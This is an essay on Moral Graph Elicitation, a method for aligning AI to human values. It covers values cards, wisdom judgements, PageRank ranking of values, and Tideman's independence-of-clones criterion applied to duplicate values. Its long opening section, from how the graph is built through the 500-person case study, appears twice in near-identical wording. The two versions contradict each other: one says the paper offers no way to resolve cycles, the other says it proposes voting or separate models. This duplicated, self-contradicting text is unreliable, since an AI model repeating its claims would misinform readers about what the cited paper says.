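# Duplicate Values, Clone Independence and Agenda Control in Moral Graphs

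## How a moral graph is built and ranked

A moral graph maps the values that a group of people hold, to guide the behaviour of an AI system. Each node is a short written description of one value, and each arrow points from one value to another that people judge wiser in a certain kind of situation. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe the graph and a procedure for building it, called Moral Graph Elicitation, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They did the work for the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, with support from an OpenAI programme on democratic inputs to AI.

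Developers have mostly steered language models in other ways, either by training them on paid raters' judgments of which of two answers is better, or by writing a list of principles, often called a constitution, and having a model judge answers against it. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody can tell from such comparisons what the raters value, and that lists of principles are vague. Even when members of the public proposed and voted on the principles in an earlier project, one of the statements they approved was "The AI should be fun."

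An algorithm ranks the values in a moral graph by the arrows that lead to them, and the institute wants the top-ranked values to shape what the model does. The ranking therefore depends on what counts as one value. If two people describe the same concern in slightly different words, somebody has to decide whether the graph gets one node or two. This decision changes where the arrows lead, even though nobody has changed their mind. How much it matters depends on how the nodes and arrows are created.

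### From interview to values card

A participant first chooses one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should take into account when it answers.

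People tend to reply with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot is instructed to look for what lies beneath it. It may ask what good thing the rule protects, or when the participant last lived by it. If no personal story comes to mind, it asks about someone the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to. It is looking for *attentional policies*, the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. Some of these are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open, which is instrumental, and look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, which reflects what they cherish. Klingefjord and colleagues count only the second kind, and define a value as a set of such criteria that people often use together in the same sort of choice.

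The interview ends in a *values card*, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of attentional policies. The list is the essential part. In a short talk on the project, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the speaker told listeners they could ignore the title and summary because a model generates them. His example was honesty. When choosing to be honest, one person attends to the limits of the evidence, another to whether a listener might read too much into the words, and a third to whether the words feel right in the body. All three would say they value honesty, but they end up with different cards in a moral graph.

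A participant's card can be far from their opening remark. In one published interview, a participant began by writing that abortion is murder. Over the next several questions, she described a pregnancy scare at college, how frightened she had been, and how little she had thought about the outcome. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", with items such as feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles. She accepted it, but only for conversations with fellow Christians, a condition that does not appear on the card. Across the study, 97% of participants reached a card. When a new card seems to describe a value already in the pool, the participant sees the existing card instead, a step known as deduplication.

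### Contexts, stories and edges

Every arrow belongs to a *moral context*, a short phrase such as "when advising someone in distress". A language model derives these phrases from the opening questions. Contexts separate values that only seem to conflict, because one value can be right for a person in a panic and another for the same person an hour later.

In a moral graph, a person considers one value "wiser" than another in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by the first, they no longer need to choose by the second. The wiser value may clarify what was really important about the old one, or balance it against other things that matter. The idea comes from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. It excludes much of what people might mean by a better value, such as one they like more or think more important.

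In the paper's parenting example, participants agreed that a parent who moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" has become wiser, since both values aim to give a child a sense of achievement and igniting curiosity does so more effectively. They did not agree on any such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moves between those two has decided that something else matters, which is a "shift in focus" in the paper's terms and adds no arrow to the graph. So a moral graph will, by design, contain values that nobody ranks against each other.

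Few people could apply the definition without preparation, so participants judge stories. GPT-4 picks out values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it writes down what both values are really about, what the move from one to the other clarified, and how each attentional policy on the old card carries over to the new one. It then writes a short story about a fictional person who used to live by the first value and now lives by the second. Each participant reads three such stories and, for each, makes a *wisdom judgement* by answering yes, no or not sure to whether the person became wiser.

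A story of this kind is an argument for one side. The prompts tell GPT-4 to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. A later study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), gives some reason for concern. Researchers had 53 people talk with a chatbot instructed to push their moral ratings up or down, and 47 of them returned for a follow-up. The researchers found lasting changes in participants' moral values. A story on a screen is surely less persuasive than a conversation with such a chatbot, but participants read it immediately before they judge.

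When a majority agrees that the move made the person wiser, the pair gets an *edge*, an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The project also screened out pairs that split opinion. A value with an edge leading away from it is *superseded* in that context. The cards, edges and contexts together form the moral graph.

### The case study

Only one run with human participants has a full write-up. The institute recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and matched them to the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The run produced a graph of 85 deduplicated values and 100 edges.

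The graph is sparse. Its 85 values form 3,570 pairs but only 100 edges, so at least 97% of the pairs have no edge in either direction. The edges also rest on few judgements. Five hundred people reading three stories each can give at most 1,500 answers, an average of fifteen per edge, and fewer after excluding stories that never led to an edge. The Meaning Alignment Institute's earlier account, *OpenAI x DFT* (October 2023), counted 71 candidate edges with enough votes to consider and dropped two of them because people disagreed about the direction. The paper appeared in March 2024 with 100 edges, so presumably more votes had come in or the threshold had changed.

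The paper reports one small cycle, a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. The ranking was computed without the cycle's edges. According to the paper, cycles are likely where a question is fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and it gives no method for resolving them. Finding only one small cycle among 100 edges is some evidence that people broadly agree on which way the arrows point, but so few pairs were compared that cycles had little opportunity to form.

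Afterwards, 89.1% of participants said they felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process scored higher on questions bearing on legitimacy than pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on them, did in two control studies of 300 people each. But the institute pointed out that nobody had used a model tuned on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences some people disliked.

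The paper describes its 89% result, the figure others are most likely to repeat, in three different ways. In the main text, participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. In the abstract, 89% thought the final graph was fair. In an appendix, 89% of those whose value others had judged less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. I would use the main text's version because it describes what participants saw.

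## How a moral graph is built and ranked

A moral graph is a map of a group's values, meant to guide the behaviour of an AI system. Each node is a short written description of one value, and each arrow runs from one value to another that people judge wiser in a certain kind of situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the graph and a procedure for producing it, Moral Graph Elicitation. The procedure is a project of the Meaning Alignment Institute, supported by OpenAI through a programme on democratic inputs to AI.

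Developers have mostly steered language models by training them on comparisons, in which paid raters say which of two answers is better, or by writing a list of principles, often called a constitution, and having a model judge answers against it. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody can tell from the comparisons what the raters value, and that lists of principles are vague. For example, when an earlier project let members of the public propose and vote on the principles, one of the resulting statements was "The AI should be fun."

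An algorithm ranks the values in a moral graph by the arrows that lead to them, and the institute wants the top-ranked values to shape what the model does. The ranking therefore depends on what counts as one value. When two people describe the same concern in slightly different words, somebody has to decide whether the graph gets one node or two. That decision changes where the arrows go, even though nobody has changed their mind. The size of the effect depends on how the nodes and arrows are created.

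### From interview to values card

A participant first chooses one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who sits at his computer and refuses to do his homework. The third question is what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then asks the participant what ChatGPT should take into account when answering.

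Participants tend to reply with a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot has instructions to look for what lies beneath it. It may ask what good thing the rule protects, or when the participant last lived by it. If no personal story comes to mind, it asks about someone the participant admires and what that person would pay attention to. It is looking for *attentional policies*, the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open, which is merely instrumental, and also look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, which reflects something the person cherishes. Only criteria of the second kind count, and Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of them that people often use together in the same sort of choice.

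The interview ends in a *values card*, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of attentional policies. The policies define the value. In a talk on the project, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the speaker told listeners they could ignore the title and summary, since a model generates them. The talk uses honesty as an example. One person trying to be honest attends to the limits of the evidence, another to whether a listener might read too much into the words, and a third to whether the words feel right in the body. All three would say they value honesty, but they would have three different cards in a moral graph.

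A participant's card can be far from their opening remark. In one published interview, a participant began by writing that abortion is murder. Over the next several questions, she described a pregnancy scare at college, how frightened she had been, and how little she had thought about the outcome. The chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", with items such as feelings of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles. She accepted it, but only for conversations with fellow Christians, a condition that does not appear on the card. Across the whole study, 97% of participants reached a card. When a new card seems to describe a value already in the pool, a step called deduplication shows the participant the existing card instead.

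### Contexts, stories and edges

Every arrow in the graph belongs to a *moral context*, a short phrase such as "when advising someone in distress". A language model derives these phrases from the opening questions. Contexts separate values that only seem to conflict, because one value can be right for a person in a panic and another for the same person once the panic has passed.

In a moral graph, "wiser" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, having learned to choose by the wiser value, they no longer need to choose by the other. This can happen because the wiser value makes clear what was really important about the old one, or because it balances the old one against other things that matter. The idea comes from the philosophers Charles Taylor and Ruth Chang. It excludes much of what people might mean by a better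 value, such as one they like more or think more important.

For example, on the parenting question, participants agreed that a parent who moves from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" has become wiser, since both aim at a child's sense of achievement and curiosity gets there more effectively. They saw no such relation between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. A parent who moves between those two has decided that something else matters. This is called a shift in focus, and no arrow is drawn for it. A moral graph will therefore, by design, contain values that nobody ranks against each other.

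Few people could apply the definition without preparation, so participants judge stories instead. GPT-4 picks out pairs of values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it writes down what both values are really about, what the move from one to the other has clarified, and how the attentional policies on the old card carry over to the new one. It then uses these notes to write a short story about a fictional person who used to live by one value and now lives by the other. Each participant reads three such stories and gives a *wisdom judgement* on each, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person became wiser.

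A story of this kind is an argument for one side. The authors write their prompts to make the move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they concede that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. Later evidence gives some reason for concern. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports this effect from a study of 53 people, 47 of whom provided follow-up data. They talked with a chatbot instructed to push their moral ratings up or down. Reading a story on a screen surely has a weaker effect than talking with a persuader, but moral graph participants read the story immediately before they judge.

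When a majority agrees that moving from one value to the other made the person wiser, the pair gets an *edge*, an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. A value with an outgoing edge is *superseded* in that context. The project also screened out pairs on which opinion was split.

### The case study

The published figures come from a single run in 2023. The institute recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The run produced a graph of 85 deduplicated values and 100 edges.

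The graph is sparse: its 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and at least 97% of those pairs have no arrow in either direction. The edges also rest on few judgements. Five hundred people reading three stories each can give at most 1,500 answers, an average of fifteen per edge, or fewer excluding stories that never led to an edge. An earlier account, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, from October 2023, counted 71 candidate edges with enough votes to consider and dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. The paper appeared in March 2024 with 100 edges, so presumably more votes had come in or the threshold had changed.

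The paper reports one small cycle, a chain of arrows that leads back to its starting point. The ranking was computed without that cycle's edges. The paper says cycles are likely where a question is fundamentally about who wins and who loses, and for those questions it proposes falling back on voting or on separate models for separate groups. One small cycle among 100 edges is a good sign that people broadly agree on which way the arrows point, though with so few pairs compared, cycles had little chance to form.

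In a survey after the process, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for the other participants. On questions related to legitimacy, the process scored higher than two control studies of 300 people each, which used pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on them. But the institute noted that nobody had used a model tuned on the graph, and that satisfaction would probably fall once the graph had consequences that some people disliked.

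Another figure, 89%, is reported in several ways. According to the main text of the paper, participants saw their own value next to two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. The abstract reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, while an appendix reports that 89% of those whose value came out as less wise endorsed the winning value over their own. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% found both the process and the output fair. The main text is the safest guide because it describes what participants saw. Since they saw only two neighbours, their approval concerns the arrows around their own value and offers little evidence about whether an algorithm fairly ranks values that lie far apart in the graph.

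### Steering a model, and what has followed

Klingefjord and colleagues sketch two ways to train a model on a moral graph. In the first, a language model identifies the moral context at each turn of a conversation and retrieves the top-ranked card for it. Human annotators, or another model, then rate possible replies by how well they follow the attentional policies on that card, and these ratings become the training data. The second method uses the whole ranking instead of only the top card. It generates a reply for every value that applies in the context, orders the replies by the position of their values in the graph, and trains a reward model (a model that scores replies during training) on the pairs.

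The paper left training for later. In its first report, the institute wanted a run with 100 questions instead of three and participants from all over the world, at a cost of $50,000. The work that followed used synthetic data instead. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress, and Klingefjord's grant proposal, *Wise AI*, promised an open model tuned on synthetic data and evaluated by crowd workers. A model appeared in 2024. The institute's model card, *WiseLLama-8B*, describes an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that learned from synthetic conversations to mark the parts of its replies inspired by a particular attentional policy. The policies came from a chain of prompts used to reason about each user's situation. The training that the card describes did not use the wisdom judgements of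 the 500 Americans.

The posts listed on the Meaning Alignment Institute's site, which go up to February 2026, include no second run with human participants. Their titles are about markets after advanced AI, institutions, and the character of models. Edelman and colleagues return to Moral Graph Elicitation as a case study, but they report no new data and note that the method does not include using the winning values to steer a model. Their open questions include whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations, and which formal properties can be established for democratic ways of aggregating values. Anyone studying how a moral graph behaves therefore still has to use the 2023 graph, for which GPT-4, now several generations old, wrote the cards and stories.

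### Ranking the values

The authors reject picking the winning value by counting how many people chose each one. They think people learn better values as they go through life, and that a popularity count would therefore pick "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge."

Their alternative goes back to a thought experiment in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (August 2023). Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. If Alice trusts Betty's judgement in this area, one might count Alice as a supporter of Carla's value too, although nobody has asked her about it. The institute had not yet decided how to add up the judgements. It thought that counting only direct votes would do most for legitimacy, but that passing votes along the arrows might find wiser values, so it proposed an adjustable setting for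 how far to pass them.

By 2024 the choice had fallen on PageRank, the algorithm that the founders of Google devised for ranking web pages. A page scores high if high-scoring pages link to it. In a moral graph the values take the place of the pages and the edges take the place of the links. With N values in the graph, the score of a value v is

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/k(u)

where the sum runs over every value u with an edge to v, and k(u) is the number of edges that leave u. Every value receives the same small amount to begin with. It then passes a fraction d of its score along its outgoing edges, in equal parts. The fraction d is the damping factor, and its customary setting is 0.85.

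Nothing points to Alice's value, so it gets the base score, b. Betty's value scores b(1 + 0.85) = 1.85b, and Carla's scores b(1 + 0.85 × 1.85), or about 2.57b. Betty's and Carla's values would tie on a count of arrows, since each has one. PageRank ranks Carla's higher because its arrow comes from a value that also has an arrow pointing to it. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals, instead of asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

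Referrals work only if trust carries over from one step to the next. The authors acknowledge that they assume this and that their data support it only for a single step. They offer one piece of evidence that PageRank brings out expertise. In 60 of the interviews on abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These interviews produced 20 distinct values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the interviews. As the authors added edges from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped a little in the order by direct votes. This example, which covers one value in one scenario, shows that the two methods can disagree. It favors PageRank only if we already accept that women with this experience hold the wiser value, which is what the example was supposed to show.

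### Seven values

Suppose one moral context has seven values. Value A supersedes B, C and D, and value X supersedes E and F. Nobody has compared A with X.

| Value | Edges from | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | b(1 + 0.85 × 3) = 3.55b | 31.6% |
| X | E, F | b(1 + 0.85 × 2) = 2.7b | 24.0% |
| B, C, D, E, F | none | b each | 8.9% each |

No edge leaves A or X, so the formula doesn't pass their scores to any value. The usual remedy is to spread those scores evenly over all seven values, which raises b but doesn't change the proportions. The shares in the table are calculated this way.

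The example is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the institute's own calculation. Klingefjord and colleagues name PageRank but give no formula or damping factor, and the institute refers readers to the project's code for the details of aggregation. The example also gives every edge the same weight, so an edge with fifteen supporters passes on as much as an edge with five. The paper's formal definition ties each edge to the user who made the judgement, so one could instead weight each edge by the number of people who agreed with it, which would change the scores.

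A wins, and under the retrieval scheme it alone would steer the model in this context, although no participant has said that A is wiser than X. A ranks above X only because it supersedes more values, and its lead of 0.85b equals the score that one superseded card contributes.

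## Tideman's criterion of independence of clones

In the seven-value example, one more card with an edge to X would eliminate A's lead. Elections can go wrong in the same way, when a candidate wins or loses only because a similar candidate is also on the ballot. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) gives a precise test for this problem.

Tideman, an economist, begins with an election he won at age twelve. He was standing for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and, after a quick calculation, nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He got 13 votes, Michelle got 12 and Charlotte got 11. If all of Charlotte's supporters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 in a two-way race.

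Political parties offer some protection against this trick, since a party usually puts up only one candidate for a post. But Tideman points out that the electorate as a whole then never gets to choose among the party's similar candidates. Deduplication in a moral graph has a similar drawback, because participants cannot compare two cards that somebody has already merged. Tideman wanted a voting rule that would let similar candidates all stand without changing anyone else's chances.

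### Clone sets

Tideman defines similarity by how people vote. A *clone set* is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or tied with any member. Voters can disagree or fully agree about the order within the group, so two candidates can be clones even if everybody considers one slightly worse than the other.

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, state the definition in symbols. Let A be the set of candidates, and write x ≻ᵢ z when voter i ranks x above z. A subset C of A, with 2 ≤ |C| < |A|, is a clone set if, for all x and y in C, every z outside C and every voter i,

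x ≻ᵢ z if and only if y ≻ᵢ z, and z ≻ᵢ x if and only if z ≻ᵢ y,

and if no voter ranks z level with a member of C.

Zavist and Tideman explain the word "clone" by picturing candidates as points in a space of attributes. If all voters see two candidates at the same point, nobody has a reason to rank a third candidate between them. They argue that a good rule should pick the same point however many candidates stand there. If the winner withdraws, the other candidate at that point should win, even if every voter thought that candidate a little worse.

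The reverse inference is weaker, because candidates who have little in common can end up next to each other on every ballot if no voter happens to hold the preferences that would separate them. Zavist and Tideman accept this because the ballots are still consistent with the candidates being very close. That seems reasonable for a large electorate but much less so for a handful of voters.

Clones are unlikely in a large electorate, because a single ballot that ranks another candidate between them is enough to break up the set. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, use the example of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush finished 537 votes ahead of Al Gore and Ralph Nader received 97,488 votes. If every Gore voter had ranked Nader second and every Nader voter had ranked Gore second, the two would have been clones, and Gore would have won if Nader had not run.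 But some voters would surely have ranked Bush between them. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, also considers perfect clones unlikely in any large political election.

### The two conditions

V(A) is the set of winners when the candidates in A stand, and it has more than one member if there is a tie. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if, whenever we strike a member x of a clone set C from every ballot and change nothing else, the rule meets two conditions.

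The condition on clones is that some member of C wins if and only if some member of C still wins after x has gone:

C ∩ V(A) ≠ ∅ if and only if (C \ {x}) ∩ V(A \ {x}) ≠ ∅.

The condition on outsiders is that any candidate y outside C wins if and only if y still wins after x has gone:

y ∈ V(A) if and only if y ∈ V(A \ {x}).

Each condition is an "if and only if" statement, so it covers adding a clone as well as removing one. If ties never occur, the condition on outsiders implies the condition on clones, because the win can't move into or out of the clone group unless some outsider starts or stops winning. The converse doesn't hold, since a rule could meet the condition on clones and still let adding or removing a losing clone change which outsider wins.

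Neither condition determines which clone should win. If x and y are clones and x wins, a clone from the same group must still win after y is removed, but if the group has three or more clones, the new winner need not be x.

Tideman reports that Chaudhuri and Roy, working at the same time, had given the same definition for what they called a "party or ideological group", and that Zavist had defined the case of two clones in a paper of his own.

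### Vote splitting and teaming

Under plurality, each voter's first choice gets one vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose twelve voters rank three candidates like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | b | a₁ | a₂ |
| 4 | a₁ | a₂ | b |
| 3 | a₂ | a₁ | b |

Nobody ranks b between a₁ and a₂, so a₁ and a₂ are clones. When all three run, b wins with five votes to four for a₁ and three for a₂, although seven of the twelve voters prefer both a₁ and a₂ to b. If a₂ withdraws, a₂'s three voters switch to a₁, who wins 7 to 5. Tideman became treasurer through the same effect, called *vote splitting*, in which an option loses because its support is divided among its clones.

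The Borda count has the opposite fault. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them. Suppose three voters rank a above b and two rank b above a, so a wins 3 to 2. b's supporters then nominate b′, whom all five voters place directly below b. The three ballots become a, b, b′ and the other two become b, b′, a.

| | a | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points without b′ | 3 | 2 | – |
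| Points with b′ | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Candidate b now wins 7 to 6. It gains a point on every ballot for ranking above b′, while a gains one only from the three voters who prefer a to b. This is *teaming*, in which adding clones of an option helps that option.

Enough clones can overturn a majority of any size short of unanimity. Suppose a fraction p of the voters prefer a to b, and b's supporters introduce k clones of b that every voter ranks directly below b. Then b overtakes a when k + 1 is greater than p/(1 − p), so one clone is enough to overturn a 60% majority and nine are enough to overturn a 90% majority.

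Clones can also help a candidate outside their group. Copeland's rule elects the candidate who beats the most others head to head. In one of Tideman's examples, with 48 voters and five candidates, y wins by beating v, w and z, while x beats only y and z. But v and w are clones, so y's lead over x comes from beating two versions of one opponent. If w drops out, x and y tie with two victories each. Copeland's rule is probably the closest of the well-known voting rules to counting the edges that lead to a value in a moral graph.

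### Rules that pass and rules that fail

Instant-runoff voting, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, gives the right result for the twelve voters. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of their ballots to the next choice still in the race, until somebody has a majority. Here a₂ drops out with three votes, all three pass to a₁, and a₁ beats b 7 to 5, the same result as if a₂ had never stood.

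Tideman proves that this always works, though ties need some care. When a clone drops out, its ballots pass to another clone if any remain, because no voter ranks an outsider between two clones. Once only one clone is left, it has all the votes it would have had as the group's only candidate. An outsider that drops out before then has fewer votes than every remaining clone, and therefore fewer than the whole group, so it would also have dropped out against a single clone.

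Tideman still had serious objections to the rule. Under it, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head can lose, and a voter can make a candidate lose by ranking them higher.

Tideman checked thirteen rules, and only one other passed. That rule, GOCHA, declares a tie whenever the leading candidates beat each other in a cycle, so he considered it only half a voting rule. Minimax, which picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest, is independent of clones that come in pairs but can fail with three. In his example, 27 voters rank three clones and an outsider, z. Each clone beats z by three votes, but the clones also beat each other in a cycle, by margins of 5, 9 and 13. Every clone therefore has a worse defeat than z does, so z wins. If one clone is removed, another clone wins.

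| Rule | Who wins | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | The candidate with the most first places | No |
| Borda | The candidate with the most points | No |
| Copeland | The candidate with the most head-to-head victories | No |
| Minimax | The candidate with the smallest worst defeat | Only for pairs of clones |
| Instant-runoff | The survivor of successive eliminations | Yes |

Tideman devised Ranked Pairs to satisfy the criterion without the drawbacks of instant-runoff voting. Two years later, he and Zavist found an election with seven candidates and nine voters in which ties made Ranked Pairs fail the criterion, and they fixed the rule with a special tie-break. Delemazure lists Ranked Pairs, instant-runoff voting and a later rule by Schulze as the main rules that satisfy the criterion.

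An easier way to make a rule pass is to look for clones before counting, hold a contest within each clone set, keep only the winner, and then apply any voting rule. Tideman considered this and rejected it, because a tiny change in the ballots can then flip the result for no good reason. Suppose the twelve voters use plurality with such a screen. The contest between the clones leaves a₁, who beats b 7 to 5. Now one of the four voters who rank a₁ first moves b above a₂. Because that ballot places b between a₁ and a₂, the screen no longer applies, and b wins with five first places. Yet a₁ still beats b 7 to 5 and a₂ 9 to 3 head to head.

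Deduplicating values cards before ranking them is a screen of this kind, but it is based on what the cards mean rather than how people vote. It probably has the same weakness, since a small change in wording can decide whether the ranking counts two borderline cards as one value or two.

### Irrelevant alternatives and spoilers

Independence of clones is a much weaker requirement than the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, though the two are easy to confuse. Under Arrow's requirement, whether x defeats y may depend only on how each voter ranks x against y, so no third candidate can affect the result, whether or not it resembles x and y. Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, any rule that turns voters' rankings into a group ranking, meets this requirement and respects unanimous preferences must copy one voter's ranking.

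Suppose three voters rank the candidates a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by two votes to one. If the rule picks a and b then withdraws, c beats a by a majority, so a loses because a losing candidate left. The same problem arises if the rule picks b or c. But no two of these candidates are next to each other on all three ballots, so there are no clones, and a rule can satisfy Tideman's criterion whatever it does with this election. Zavist and Tideman see their criterion as a weaker form of "choice consistency across agendas", which no practical rule can satisfy because of cycles.

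A candidate who is nobody's clone can still spoil an election by changing who wins without winning it. Holliday and Pacuit give a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, which used instant-runoff voting. Out of 100 voters, 66 prefer the Democrat to the Progressive, so the Democrat would win a race between the two. When a Republican joins, 37 voters rank the Republican first, 34 the Progressive and 29 the Democrat. The Democrat is eliminated, and the Progressive beats the Republican 63 to 37.

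This result is consistent with instant-runoff voting being independent of clones. The only clones in the example are the Democrat and the Progressive, since no voter ranks the Republican between them. One of them wins the three-way race, so Tideman's criterion requires only that if either withdraws, the other beats the Republican. Each would do so by 63 to 37. The criterion does not cover the Republican joining or leaving, because the Republican is not a clone. Composition consistency would require the Democrat, the stronger of the two clones, to win, because under it a rule must pick the best group and then the best member of that group.

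Holliday and Pacuit propose a separate requirement for such cases, *immunity to spoilers*. If a would win without b, and more voters prefer a to b than b to a, then a should still win when b joins the race but does not win. Neither requirement implies the other. Minimax and Copeland's rule are immune to spoilers but not independent of clones, and the reverse is true of instant-runoff voting. Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, satisfies both requirements. A method for ranking values in a moral graph could therefore be unaffected by duplicates and still change its winner when somebody adds a value unlike any of the others.

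### From ballots to edges

Tideman's definition assumes that every voter ranks every candidate, but nobody ranks every value in a moral graph. In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, each participant judged only three pairs of values.

If missing pairs were treated as ties, hardly any candidates would meet the definition of clones, because a tie with an outsider disqualifies a candidate from a clone set and almost all pairs in the 2023 graph lack an edge. A missing edge is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody read a story about that pair, or that participants read one and disagreed or saw only a shift in focus.

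A closer counterpart to the moral graph in voting theory is what Holliday and Pacuit call the *margin graph*. An arrow runs from a to b if more voters prefer a to b than b to a, and it is labeled with the size of the majority. (These arrows point to the loser, while those in a moral graph point to the wiser value.) Copeland's rule, minimax and Ranked Pairs can be computed from this graph alone. If x and y are clones, every voter ranks them on the same side of any other candidate z, so the arrow between x and z has the same direction and size as the one between y and z.

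This property of clones still makes sense when there are no ballots, so it can serve as the definition for a moral graph. In a given context, two values are clones if they have the same edges to and from every other value. Writing u → w for an edge from u to w, cards u and v are clones if, for every other card w,

u → w if and only if v → w, and w → u if and only if w → v.

An edge between u and v doesn't affect whether they are clones, just as voters may prefer one clone to another. A larger group is a clone set if all its members have the same edges to and from every value outside the group. If the edges have weights, the weights must match too. Exact matches will be rare when each edge is based on about fifteen judgements.

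Tideman's conditions then need little change. Winning means ranking first in a context, and removing a clone means deleting its card and the edges attached to it. A member of the clone set should rank first if and only if some member still does after the deletion, and a value outside the set should rank first if and only if it still does after the deletion. These conditions are enough if a model follows only the top card. If its training uses the whole ranking, any two values outside the set should also stay in the same order.

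On full rankings, every set of clones in Tideman's sense is also one in the graph sense, but some sets are clones only in the graph sense. Suppose three voters rank x, z, y; y, z, x; and x, y, z. Both x and y beat z by two votes to one, so they have the same arrows to and from z and are clones in the graph sense. They aren't clones in Tideman's sense, because two of the three voters put z between them.

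In a graph with few edges, unrelated values must often count as clones by accident. Among the seven values, B, C and D each have a single edge, which leads to A. They are clones by the graph definition even if one is about patience, one about honesty and one about courage. Two values with no edges are also clones. The average value in the 2023 graph has only 2.4 edges, incoming and outgoing combined, so it would be surprising if no unrelated values happened to have matching edges.

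Unlike a duplicate candidate in an election, a duplicate value in a moral graph also uses up judgements. Voters rank the whole field, so adding a name to the ballot leaves every other comparison intact. In a moral graph, a story about a duplicate takes the place of a story about some other pair. Tideman's conditions compare two results with all the other judgements held fixed, but two real runs, one with the duplicate and one without, would also differ in which other pairs were judged.

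Real duplicates can also fail to be clones. Suppose two cards describe being honest about the limits of the evidence, in slightly different words. GPT-4 chooses which pairs become stories, and it might pair one of these cards with A and the other with X. If participants agree with both stories, the two cards end up with edges to different values, and only someone who reads the cards could tell that they mean the same thing.

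## When two descriptions are the same value

Calling two values cards the same could mean at least four things. The cards may use similar words. They may lie close together in *embedding space*, where an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts about similar things. They may contain the same attentional policies, so that two people choosing by them would look for the same things. Or participants may give the same wisdom judgements about both, so that the cards have the same edges to and from every other value and are clones in the graph sense.

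All four usually coincide, because people who care about the same thing tend to describe it in similar words and judge it alike. A deduplication procedure still has to use one of them, and the choice matters for cards where the four differ.

### Three hard cases

Klingefjord and colleagues include cards for the three kinds of honesty in the institute's talk: "Epistemic Humility", which involves attending to the evidence, "Honest Exchange", to the listener, and "Embodied Authenticity", to the body. These are three different values because their attentional policies differ, although a survey that asked for values in one word would count them as one.

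The two cards overlap, though, with four items each and one nearly in common. "Honest Exchange" lists opportunities to acknowledge the limits of one's own knowledge, and "Epistemic Humility" has an item about acknowledging the boundaries of one's understanding. If a value is a set of attentional policies, then strictly speaking any difference between two sets makes them different values, and hardly any two people would share one. A looser reading needs a rule for how much overlap is enough, which the definition doesn't include.

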